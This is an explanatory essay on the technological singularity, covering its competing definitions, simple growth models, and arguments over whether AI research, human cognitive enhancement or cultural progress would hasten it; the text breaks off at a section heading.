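# AI Research, Cognitive Enhancement or Cultural Progress: What Would Hasten a Technological Singularity

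## What a singularity is and what it would take to hasten one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. In most accounts, some mind, human or artificial, improves the minds that come after it, and those improve their own successors better and sooner. People who take the idea seriously disagree about what would hasten a singularity. Some point to research on artificial intelligence (AI), others to raising human intelligence, and others think that better ideas and institutions would hasten it with human brains as they are. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much a cleverer researcher speeds up research, and partly because "singularity" has carried several meanings since the 1950s.

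### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend and colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In one sentence of *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life that came with it. He wrote that the trend seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He did not mention smarter minds. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often by going to infinity.

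Seven years later, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine, he argued, would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often omit.

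"Unquestionably" is too strong, because Good's argument needs a premise he did not state. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied it in *The Singularity* (2010). He called it the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis could be false. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in intelligence in one generation of machines yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine would still design a better one, as Good said, but the gains would compound to only about 21 per cent, however many generations followed, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

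Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, joined von Neumann's word to Good's mechanism. In a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and to be exact about it added that a date before 2005 or after 2030 would be a surprise. The argument for speed rests on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such trials at much higher speed would open a similar gap over humans. Vinge named four means by which science might get there:

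- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users may reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological science that improves the natural human intellect.

Vinge called the contrasting approach through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification (IA) and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI.

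All four means end in a mind better than any human one, and Vinge insisted on this because "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Von Neumann, in Vinge's reading, had been thinking of normal progress. Vinge's definition excludes ordinary progress, however impressive, and he also predicted that without superhumanity such progress would run out, leaving only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In his account of a failed singularity, computer hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would own very powerful machines that never woke up, and the period would look like a golden age even though progress had ended. Gunther Stent had predicted something similar in his 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age*, but Vinge pointed out that Stent himself named transhuman intelligence as enough to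 break the prediction.

To explain why ordinary minds might never reach a singularity, however much time they had, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. The example is a good argument against the idea that speed alone makes a mind superhuman, but a weaker one against the idea that human culture could keep progressing by itself, because each generation of humans, unlike dogs, starts from what the last one recorded.

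### Three meanings of the word

By the 2000s, people used the word in many senses besides Vinge's. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) listed nine meanings and sorted them into three main groups: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already divided the discussion in much the same way and linked each group to a school of thought.

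**Accelerating change** is the idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so that change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. In the strong version of the idea, technology grows along smooth curves that can be used to predict when future inventions will arrive.

A **prediction horizon** is a point past which forecasts fail. Yudkowsky credits this meaning to Vinge and explains it with chess: to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, one would have to play at Deep Blue's level. The same would hold for a mind cleverer than ours and everything it did. (One can still predict that Deep Blue will beat a beginner, so the failure need not be total.)

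An **intelligence explosion** is Good's loop, in which minds design better minds, which design better ones still, at a rising pace.

In their mild forms the three ideas support one another, but Yudkowsky noticed that the strong forms conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, denies the horizon by predicting what lies beyond it. They also deny the explosion, because smarter designers would have made computing power grow faster than the trend long before 2099. Chalmers takes the intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity". He also keeps a loose sense, for rapid change with unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, for speed and intelligence that go to infinity.

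The date of a singularity can differ by a century or more depending on which meaning is used. One of Sandberg's nine meanings is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when progress is fastest and begins to slow. Sandberg reports that D. J. LePoire fitted such curves to the history of physics and found that the centre fell on 1925, which would mean that physics has already had its singularity in this sense.

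Some heads of AI companies now apply the word to the present. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* quotes Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, as saying in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as placing humanity in its "foothills" two months earlier. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic lectured at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October, and when he published the lecture in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he called it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". The scientist Gary Marcus disputed the July claims in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of the executives had defined the term, and argued that the world met none of the several definitions he tried, including growth beyond human control, the merging of brains with computers, and a future nobody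 can foresee. Some of this dispute would disappear if both sides said which meaning they intended. Clark points to AI working at the frontier of science, which is good evidence of accelerating change. Good's explosion also requires AI systems to be improving their successors, with each round making the next easier or quicker. A singularity in the sense of a horizon would be harder to recognise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares crossing it to falling into a black hole, because everything still looks the same to the person falling.

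### Changing minds and changing what minds know

There are two kinds of proposed ways to hasten a singularity. The first is directly engineering minds, whether brains or AI systems. This includes AI research and cognitive enhancement, which means raising human thinking ability by genetic, medical or technical means. The second is cultural progress, which means improving shared knowledge, methods and institutions without redesigning minds. Examples include double-entry bookkeeping, the controlled experiment and the scientific journal. Some writers call this memetic progress, treating ideas as units (memes) that copy themselves from person to person, so that the ones that spread best come to dominate.

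The line between cultural progress and mind engineering is blurry in places. Chalmers lists genetic, pharmacological and surgical ways to enhance a brain and then adds "or even educationally", but education changes what a brain has learned and not its design, so by the definitions above it is culture. Vinge's networks are harder to classify. People on the internet have the same brains as before but better means of sharing what they know, which sounds like cultural progress. Yet Vinge was prepared to count the network and its users together as one superhuman entity. Two people could agree on every fact about such a network and still disagree about whether culture or mind engineering had produced the result.

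### The simplest feedback loop

One equation covers the feedback that all these routes rely on:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is whatever is growing, perhaps the ability of AI systems or a society's stock of technology. The left side is the rate at which A grows, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p, the growth exponent, measures how strongly that rate depends on the current level of A. Doubling A less than doubles the rate if p is below 1, exactly doubles it if p is 1, and more than doubles it if p is above 1. Ord (2026) goes through these cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writing r for the exponent.

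A simple numerical example shows how much depends on this. Let A start at 1 and let k be 0.1 per year, so growth begins at 10 per cent a year in every case.

| Years until A reaches | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 36.6 | 20.8 | 8.75 |
| 16 | 60.0 | 27.7 | 9.4 |
| 1,024 | 620 | 69.3 | 9.99 |

With p at one half, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the one before. With p at 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 6.9 years. With p at 2, growth is hyperbolic and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, which add up to 10 years, so A passes every finite level before year 10. For any p above 1, the curve reaches infinity at time A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1)), where A₀ is the starting level.

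An exponent only slightly above 1 still gives a finite date, but a later one, which is year 100 at p = 1.1. The first doubling then takes 6.7 years, against 6.9 for the exponential, a difference too small to detect in ordinary noisy data. By year 90, A has grown by a factor of about 8,100 under the exponential and ten billion under the hyperbola. Early measurements of growth are therefore weak evidence about whether a singularity is coming.

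Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some limit would take over first, and the hyperbola would turn out to be the early part of a curve that flattens, though it could still describe an enormous rise before then. Sandberg makes a similar point by comparison with theories of gravity, which stop applying where they have mathematical singularities. Ord adds that growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. If A grows at a rate proportional to A times its logarithm, it follows a double exponential and stays finite at every date. The generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes, also matters, because a loop with a fixed generation time cannot produce a vertical asymptote.

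A in the equation does not have to be intelligence. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which people live at subsistence level, so better technology leads to a larger population. Technology grows in proportion to the number of people multiplied by the existing technology, since more people have more ideas and old ideas help with new ones. Together, these assumptions make population grow in proportion to its own square, as in the p = 2 column of the table, without any improvement in people's brains. World population roughly followed this kind of curve for a long time, until around 1970.

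### Four questions that often get confused

The claim that AI, enhancement or culture "is the way to a singularity" could mean that the route is necessary, so that no singularity would happen without it, or that it is sufficient and would bring one about if people pursued nothing else. It could also mean that the route is the fastest, so that extra effort there now would bring the date forward most, or that hastening a singularity this way would be good.

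Vinge thought any of the four means might produce a singularity, which makes each of them potentially sufficient and none of them necessary. Literacy is necessary for all four, but another literacy campaign might not bring any of them noticeably closer. Whether a singularity is desirable is a separate question. Good began his 1965 article by stating that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge accepted the same mechanism but admitted that he sometimes wished he could watch from a thousand years away. He also believed that if a singularity was possible at all, competition between nations and companies would bring it about anyway.

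Whether cultural progress alone would be sufficient depends on what "singularity" means. If a singularity is accelerating change, culture could be enough. Kremer's model shows that this is mathematically possible, but whether it happens is an empirical question. If a singularity is a prediction horizon, the answer depends on why prediction fails. Vinge thought it would fail because of superhuman minds, which culture alone does not supply. But Sandberg also describes a model by Hamacher in which prices and quantities adjust to each other in turn. For some supply and demand curves, a small initial uncertainty grows exponentially until forecasts are worthless, so the model produces a prediction horizon without superhuman minds.

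If a singularity is an intelligence explosion, cultural progress alone cannot produce one. This follows from the definitions, since an intelligence explosion requires better minds and cultural progress leaves minds as they are. Culture could still be necessary, and it could even be the fastest route in practice. AI researchers and geneticists rely on methods, journals, funding rules and training that earlier people invented, and improving any of those might bring engineered minds sooner than the same effort spent in the laboratory. Vinge's forecast that ordinary progress would level off without superhuman minds, unlike his definition, could turn out to be false. Unaided human culture would then keep accelerating, but this would not be a singularity by his definition.

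## The case for AI research as the decisive route

People who call AI research the decisive route to a singularity usually mean that extra effort there would hasten it most. Some go further and say that no other route would lead to one. Both claims rest on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and on the fact that software is much easier than a brain to copy, speed up and alter.

In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that also appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom points out that minor differences in brain volume and wiring between humans and other apes have had major consequences for what each has achieved. Computers allow far greater differences, so he thinks the consequences will probably be greater still. This argument is only suggestive, because a small change, such as one that made language possible, can matter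 more than a large change of another kind. The specific advantages of software make a stronger case.

### What software can do that brains cannot

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists the advantages of digital minds that increase as computers improve. The most important is probably copying. An AI system's code and memory are both data, so its owners can copy it with everything it has learned, pause the copies and restart them when there is work. A brain can't be copied this way, so even identical twins each have to learn to read. By one estimate in the report, keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many more people takes years. Running twenty times as many artificial researchers might take hours if existing computers could be switched from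 other work, or weeks if new ones had to be installed.

Copying an AI also avoids the years of learning that each human researcher needs. A new model needs one long training run, and every copy then starts work with the result. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, cites the "ten-year rule" that nobody achieves outstanding performance in any field with less than ten years of effort. Mozart began composing symphonies at four and took another 13 years to write outstanding ones. Better teaching or a better brain might shorten this period, but children would still have to learn for themselves what their parents already know.

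*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the usual figures that computer components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. These figures show how much room there is for faster thinking, but they don't measure how fast any AI system thinks, because one thought may take a computer billions of operations. Biological enhancement, by contrast, would have to work within the speed limits set by the chemistry of neurons. Faster thinking helps less where thinking is not the slow step, since a digital researcher still has to wait for chemical reactions and for factories to make new chips.

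An AI system can spread over as many machines as its owners can pay for and move to better ones later, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. It can hold much of the internet in memory and take in several books in seconds. People can get some of these benefits by using a computer, but they have to read the results at human speed. The supply of hardware is also growing quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on it grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together these give 11.25-fold annual growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), which they round down to tenfold. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still cut the cost of a fixed task about fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion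 today would cost roughly $15,000 in eight years. Much of the case for AI rests on this trend, because cheaper computing strengthens the other advantages too and would widen the gap between people and AI even if no single system became smarter.

Engineers also have an AI system's complete code, and they can try a change on one copy, keep it if it helps and go back to the original if it does not. A genetic change in an embryo takes about two decades to show its full effect on an adult's thinking, and there is no earlier version to restore. This difference is easy to exaggerate, though, because most of a modern AI system consists of billions of numbers learned in training. Nobody can read them as a programmer reads code, so changing the system usually means training it further.

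Copies of one AI system can also share what they learn. When the copies work on different tasks, engineers can average the corrections that training makes to each copy's internal numbers and apply the average to all of them, so every copy learns from every task. People share experience through speech and writing, which are slow and lose most of the detail. Bostrom thinks direct downloads from brain to brain are infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way, according to *SRG 4*, the reading group's summary of an earlier chapter. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, thinks slow communication has benefited people by forcing them to form compact models of the world and of one another, which a machine that can transmit everything may never need to do. Training on human writing seems to have given AI systems many human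 abstractions anyway, though it is less clear whether they can form new ones.

A human mind could have all these advantages only by becoming software itself.

### Four pathways beyond human level

The advantages lead to a singularity only if AI reaches roughly human level and keeps improving. Genewein and colleagues use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. An ASI (artificial superintelligence), by their definition, must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They fix the date because experts with unlimited technology could always build an ASI and have it solve the problem. They see four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could all operate at once.

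The simplest approach is to keep scaling up models, data and computing power. Performance has so far risen fairly predictably with all three. High-quality human text may run out later this decade, after which developers would rely more on simulations and AI-generated data. Even if no single system becomes a genius, millions or billions of human-level systems, each running at many times human speed, would very likely reach the threshold together.

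Another possibility is a paradigm shift to a fundamentally different design or training method, such as hardware that works more like neurons or training by trial and error from the very start. This could remove limits that scaling runs into, but nobody can forecast when such a shift will happen, so it adds little to a prediction.

A group of AI systems could also be superintelligent, just as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Communication would be much easier than in a human organisation. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so it would need fewer layers of managers. But human groups gain a lot from having members who know different things, and it is unclear how much a group of near-identical copies would gain. Collectives and scaling both resemble Kremer's population model, in which more people produce more ideas, except that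 AI systems could be added within weeks.

The remaining pathway is recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that leads to better AI. Genewein and colleagues divide it into three mechanisms with names from human evolution:

- In "genetic" improvement, AI systems write better code for their successors or design better chips.
- In "memetic" improvement, they produce proofs, software tools and other data that later systems learn from. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in this way, by training on its own games while its design stayed the same.
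- In "cooperative" improvement, specialisation saves resources, which then pay for more systems and more specialisation.

In recent human history the genetic mechanism has been too slow to matter much, and nearly all progress has come from the other two. AI systems could use all three quickly. This may be the best argument for the AI route, because it is consistent with the power of culture. AI systems got their initial knowledge from human culture, and they could accumulate a culture of their own while also redesigning themselves.

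Two obstacles could hinder this. The first is that self-improvement needs a way to tell a better system from a worse one, and nobody has a test of general ability above the human level that is both reliable and quick to scale. The second is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis of Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's co-authors. Lerchner doubts that a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the science known before Newton, would arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. If AI systems only recombine human concepts, their progress might slow to the pace at which experiments supply new ones. AI has since proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, so it can clearly go beyond what people know. But mathematicians had already stated that problem and knew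 what would count as a proof, so the result is weak evidence that AI can invent concepts from raw data. The barrier would also apply more to single systems than to groups, and a large group could still be superintelligent through speed and numbers.

### Bostrom's five paths

In 2014, Bostrom compared AI with other routes to superintelligence in the book and in an essay for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*.

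| Path | How it would work | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Programmers find a workable design through brain science, mathematics or sheer computing power | Very high limits, but an unclear path that might involve sudden jumps |
| Whole brain emulation | Microscopes scan thin slices of a preserved brain, and a computer runs the resulting model | Needs very sophisticated tools but no deep new theory |
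| Biological enhancement | Genetic selection and other methods raise human intelligence | Likely to work after enough incremental progress |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Implants connect brains to computers | Unlikely to produce superintelligence |
| Networks and organisations | Better communication, incentives and ways of pooling information make groups more capable | Already improving gradually |

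AI ranks first among the routes for the level of intelligence it can reach. Bostrom holds that machines can process far more information than a biological cortex "however far enhanced". Genetic methods might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived, which *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* classes as a weak form of superintelligence. In 2014, however, Bostrom had more confidence in the slow, incremental paths than in AI.

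Work on the other paths also advances AI. People trying to emulate a brain would learn some of its principles long before they could copy one faithfully. Programmers could use those principles in "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain without reproducing it. Smarter people and better-run organisations would make faster progress in computer science. Bostrom therefore expected most of the paths to end in machine superintelligence.

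Brain-computer interfaces come last because brain surgery is risky, the eyes already take in information very well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks that an implant would not relieve.

Bostrom also argued that having several paths makes it more likely that one will succeed. This argument would be stronger if the paths were independent. If most of them end in machine superintelligence, anything that made it impossible would block most of them. His doubts about AI carry less weight now than in 2014, when nobody knew which method would work. Genewein and colleagues now say that the likely design of a human-level system is more concrete than ever, though still uncertain.

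### Scaling up a bird

Yudkowsky compared AI with human enhancement more directly in a 2008 chapter. He considered an extreme proposal to scan people into computers neuron by neuron and upgrade them to superintelligence before anyone built an AI. He argued that simulating every relevant detail of a brain would take far more computing power than the brain itself has. Researchers who could scan a brain so finely would already have spent years studying detailed pictures of working neural circuits, and to upgrade the result they would have to understand how its parts produce intelligence. With that much computing power and knowledge, they could have built an AI sooner. Yudkowsky concluded that it would prove "easier to build a 747 from scratch, than to scale up an existing bird".

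He had other reasons that apply to milder kinds of enhancement. The brain did not evolve to be modified, and even shifting its chemical balance can trigger mental illness. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 achieves little more than finding someone who is already very clever. He also feared that regulators would refuse to approve the experiments. But he did not claim strong confidence that AI was the easier route, and wrote that he would be pleased to be wrong.

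The comparison with the 747 works well against emulation but less well against genetic selection. A breeder can produce bigger birds without knowing any aerodynamics, and choosing embryos by polygenic score (a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants) requires only a correlation between genes and test results. Selection's weakness is instead that no amount of breeding turns a bird into a 747. AI research turned out to have a short cut like the breeder's. Yudkowsky wanted people to create AI as "the exact application of an exact art", but developers reached today's systems largely by training bigger networks on more data, with no agreed theory of intelligence. AI has moved faster than enhancement, as he expected, but partly because of this short cut, which he did not give as a reason.

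In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare enhancing humans to building a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car. Such a horse is possible in principle, but nobody would manage to build one by the time the first racing cars appeared. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, estimates that the available enhancements would let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most. AI would keep improving while brains stayed much the same, so a partnership of the two would soon be effectively an AI system. These arguments concern what happens once AGI exists, and they do not settle how much enhanced people could do before then.

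### Is AI necessary?

The claim that no singularity can happen without AI usually rests on the argument that enhanced people would build AI that surpasses them. If a genetic programme produced people more capable than anyone alive today, they would be better at computer science, among other things, and so, as Bostrom wrote in The Conversation, enhancement "would hasten the day when machines overtake us". Their AI systems would eventually surpass them and take over the work of improvement. On this view, enhancement could lead to a singularity only through AI.

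The prediction is plausible because a refusal to build AI would have to hold everywhere and for a long time to prevent it. Enhanced people might still refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to stop building AI now, for fear of losing control of it, while continuing to work on human augmentation.

Even if the prediction that AI would follow enhancement is right, it does not show that an intelligence explosion requires AI. If enhanced people improved their successors at a rising pace, an explosion would be under way before any AI took over. Shulman also expects advanced AI to develop whole brain emulation quickly, yet nobody concludes from this that AI is only a detour on the way to emulation.

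To show that AI is necessary, one would have to argue that no singularity could happen in a world where AI is impossible or permanently banned. In the discussion below *SRG 4*, a reader rewrote Good's argument with "person" in place of "machine". This version is as valid as the original and needs the same extra premise, Chalmers's proportionality thesis, but the premise is harder to believe about brains because skulls and slow neurons limit what any set of genes can build. Another reader objected that even someone far more intelligent than von Neumann would lack the time and memory to become an expert in every field. The gains would therefore probably shrink after some number of generations, though they might first add up to a great deal.

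Whether that is enough depends on how one defines the singularity. Vinge's definition requires greater-than-human intelligence, which Bostrom's population of people smarter than anyone who has ever lived would arguably have, so AI is not necessary in that sense. An intelligence explosion that continues far beyond the human level probably does require digital minds, but they need not come from AI research, because an emulated human could also be copied and run faster.

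If cognitive enhancement hastens AI, as Bostrom believes, then funding enhancement might bring about a singularity sooner than funding AI research directly, even if AI is the final step. This depends on how soon AI would arrive anyway. A child who develops from an embryo selected today will not be doing research for at least twenty years, so embryo selection can hasten human-level AI only if it is otherwise more than twenty years away.

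## The case for enhancing human minds

The first people to write about amplifying human intelligence wanted to do it with machines rather than by changing the brain. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby noted that IQ tests found few people above 150 and nobody above 200. He compared looking for cleverer people to the Romans trying to breed stronger slaves, when the real gain in physical power would come from the steam engine. He wanted machines that could search through far more possible answers than their designers could. For *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded his own work and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding data and plotting graphs. If a computer had done this instantly, he would have had nearly seven times as long to think.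 Licklider expected machines to outdo people at most kinds of thinking eventually, but only after a period of perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500 in which people and computers made the main advances together. Douglas Engelbart published *Augmenting Human Intellect* in 1962. His team built tools for handling information, used them in their own work and improved them as they went.

### Vinge's easier road

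Vinge argued that intelligence amplification (IA) is "a much easier road" than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. In his view, AI researchers would have to work out what people really are and then build all of that into machines, whereas IA researchers can start with a working mind and add to it. He found possible precedents in biology. A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life as we know it began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind based on growing crystals, and Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms is a great driving force in evolution.

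He proposed seven projects that computer scientists could start on at once:

- programs that combine human intuition with computing power on problems people usually leave to machines;
- tools that merge an artist's taste with computer graphics;
- chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers;
- interfaces that people can use away from a desk;
- decision software that takes guidance from its users as well as advising them;
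- local networks that make a team more effective than its members;
- the internet, treated as a single tool made of people and machines.

Vinge thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring about a singularity first, while direct links to the brain were further off. In the magazine version of the paper, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he estimated that a connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but only if surgeons could place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around such a link.

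Smartphones and the internet have since realized two of the seven projects without producing a superhuman mind. Teams of humans and computers played better chess than computers alone for some years, until chess programs became so strong that a human partner added little. This is a general problem for IA, because only the machine half of the team keeps improving. Vinge came close to conceding this in notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), where he wrote that the human side of a network can never exceed a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

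He also assumed that AI researchers would have to understand the mind before they could build one. They largely didn't need to, because they could train AI on human writing. This also let AI research, like human enhancement, build on what evolution and culture had already achieved. The best remaining case for enhancing humans is therefore the case for changing the brain itself.

### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

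The philosopher David Pearce proposed a biological version of Good's loop in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012). He expected parents to start by choosing embryos and later to have their children's genes edited. Each generation would be cleverer than the last, but he thought the gains would take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years" to build up, too long to count as a singularity. He thought adults could make faster progress by editing their own genes. They would use the intelligence gained from each edit to plan the next, first simulating the results with AI software. Unlike the effects of a drug, the gains would last and accumulate.

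Pearce's own example shows how complicated this could become. Mice with extra copies of a gene called NR2B learn better, but they also seem to feel more pain. Someone who copied the change might add a variant of another gene, SCN9A, to reduce the pain, but would then have to worry about how the two changes interact.

For the loop to work, an edit has to raise intelligence, the gain has to make the next edit better or quicker, and the person has to find out fairly soon whether it worked. All three conditions face problems. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement and strongly supports it, gives an optimistic ceiling for adult gene editing of two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points) in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024). Editing is limited in adults because the brain has passed through its main periods of learning, many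 of the relevant genes are no longer active, and the edits don't reach every cell. The loop might therefore run out of useful edits after a few rounds. A commenter on the overview suggested that a gain of two standard deviations would be enough to start an explosion, because cleverer people would find the next improvement. The reply was that an adult who suddenly gained that much intelligence would still need perhaps ten years to master the field that the next improvement required.

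The worst problem is getting feedback on which edits work. Pearce admits that proper trials of genetic enhancement would take decades, and he expects people to go ahead without them. That would save time, but someone who has changed twenty genes and feels cleverer can't tell which changes helped, or which will do harm in ten years. Simulation would have to provide that information. In a reply printed with Pearce's essay, the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh objects that software good enough to test a redesigned person would be as great a leap as the intelligence explosion it was meant to make possible. He adds that roboticists in the 1980s tried to build intelligence in layers and found that each new layer caused errors in the ones below, until by the fourth they were spending all their effort on side effects. Repeated gene editing might run into the same problem. Simulating how an edit would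 change someone's thinking also comes close to emulating their brain, and anyone who could do that would have no need to edit a living person.

Pearce also prefers biology because he believes that digital computers will never be conscious in any important sense. He thinks the highest kind of intelligence requires consciousness, partly because it involves understanding what other minds feel. He acknowledges that his theory of consciousness is not mainstream. Even if it is right, Good's intelligence explosion requires only skill at designing machines, and Pearce accepts that growing computer power speeds up the mathematical and logical kind of intelligence that programmers use.

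### Could enhanced people be superintelligent?

Enhancement might matter a great deal even without such a loop. Enhanced people could themselves count as superintelligent, speed up all research (including AI research), or have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would reach. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above the mean. That corresponds to an IQ of 205, just inside the range that Ashby found empty. On a normal curve, only about one person in a trillion would reach it, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so such a person has probably never existed. Nobody knows what they could do, since IQ scores only rank people against one another. They would probably reason better than anyone in history, which is only a weak form of superintelligence.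 Benson-Tilsen does not want to go further, because changing the process that creates humans carries many risks. He therefore proposes a single large step and does not plan for an intelligence explosion.

There are several ways around the common objection that if evolution could easily have made us cleverer, it would have done so already. Benson-Tilsen accepts a version of this objection, called Algernon's law, which holds that any change evolution could have made to the brain but did not make must have been useless or harmful to reproduction. A brain that burns more energy was a serious handicap when food was scarce but is hardly one now. People may also care more about intelligence than about having the most descendants. And natural selection removes harmful mutations only up to a point, so a genome with unusually few of them might produce a better brain without any new design.

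The overview compares several methods:

| Method | What it would involve | Benson-Tilsen's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering | Growing a child from a cell with many genetic variants linked to high IQ | "This is the way that will work", though nobody can yet reliably give such a cell the chemical marks it needs to develop normally |
| Adult gene editing | Putting the same variants into an adult's brain cells | Difficult to deliver, with a much lower ceiling |
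| Brain-to-brain connections | Electrodes that link distant areas of one brain, or two people's brains | A major effect within one brain probably needs over a million connections, and current implants have fewer than ten thousand |
| Signalling molecules | Drugs that might, for example, restore a child's ability to learn | May not make sense, and the side effects are unknown |
| Neuron transplants | Adding over 100 million lab-grown neurons | Risky surgery, and the new cells might not connect properly |
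| Brain emulation | Running a scanned brain on a computer and improving it | Harder and riskier than starting from a living brain |
| Support for thinking | Search engines, mathematical proof, better research groups | Hard to improve, because nobody can see or fully understand how people think |

Benson-Tilsen also scored the methods in a summary table but called the scores "made-up numbers", so the ranking is one well-informed person's judgement. By the overview's arithmetic, even very strong selection with the top-ranked method would yield only about 50 IQ points using present genetic predictors, less than half of the 105 needed to reach the goal.

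This ranking reverses Ashby's advice by putting breeding first and tools near the bottom. *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009) defines enhancement broadly enough to include external aids, but Benson-Tilsen dismisses most software aids as "weaksauce".

### Would enhancement speed up research?

Cleverer people would presumably be better at every kind of research. If average IQ rose by only 5 points and the spread stayed the same, a normal curve implies that the number of people above 145 would almost triple and the number above 160 would nearly quadruple. If top researchers come mostly from this range, even modest enhancement could give science many more of them.

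How much this would speed up research depends on how much of the work is thinking. If Licklider's record was typical, a brain that thought twice as fast would have saved only 7.5 per cent of the working day, because thinking took up 15 per cent of it and preparation took the rest. As computers take over the preparation, thinking becomes a larger share of the remaining work, so a better brain would help more. But AI systems have also begun to do the thinking, which reduces that benefit.

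Enhancing human minds could either speed up or slow down AI research. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) concedes that if there were more very clever people, many of them would work on making AI more capable. But it also argues that there would be less reason to take risks with AI if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, and that cleverer heads of AI laboratories might see the dangers sooner and stop. This could delay a singularity. The first claim seems more likely to hold, because companies and countries would still compete, and an AI system that anyone can copy would still be cheaper to employ than a genius.

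### Can a few people do what many cannot?

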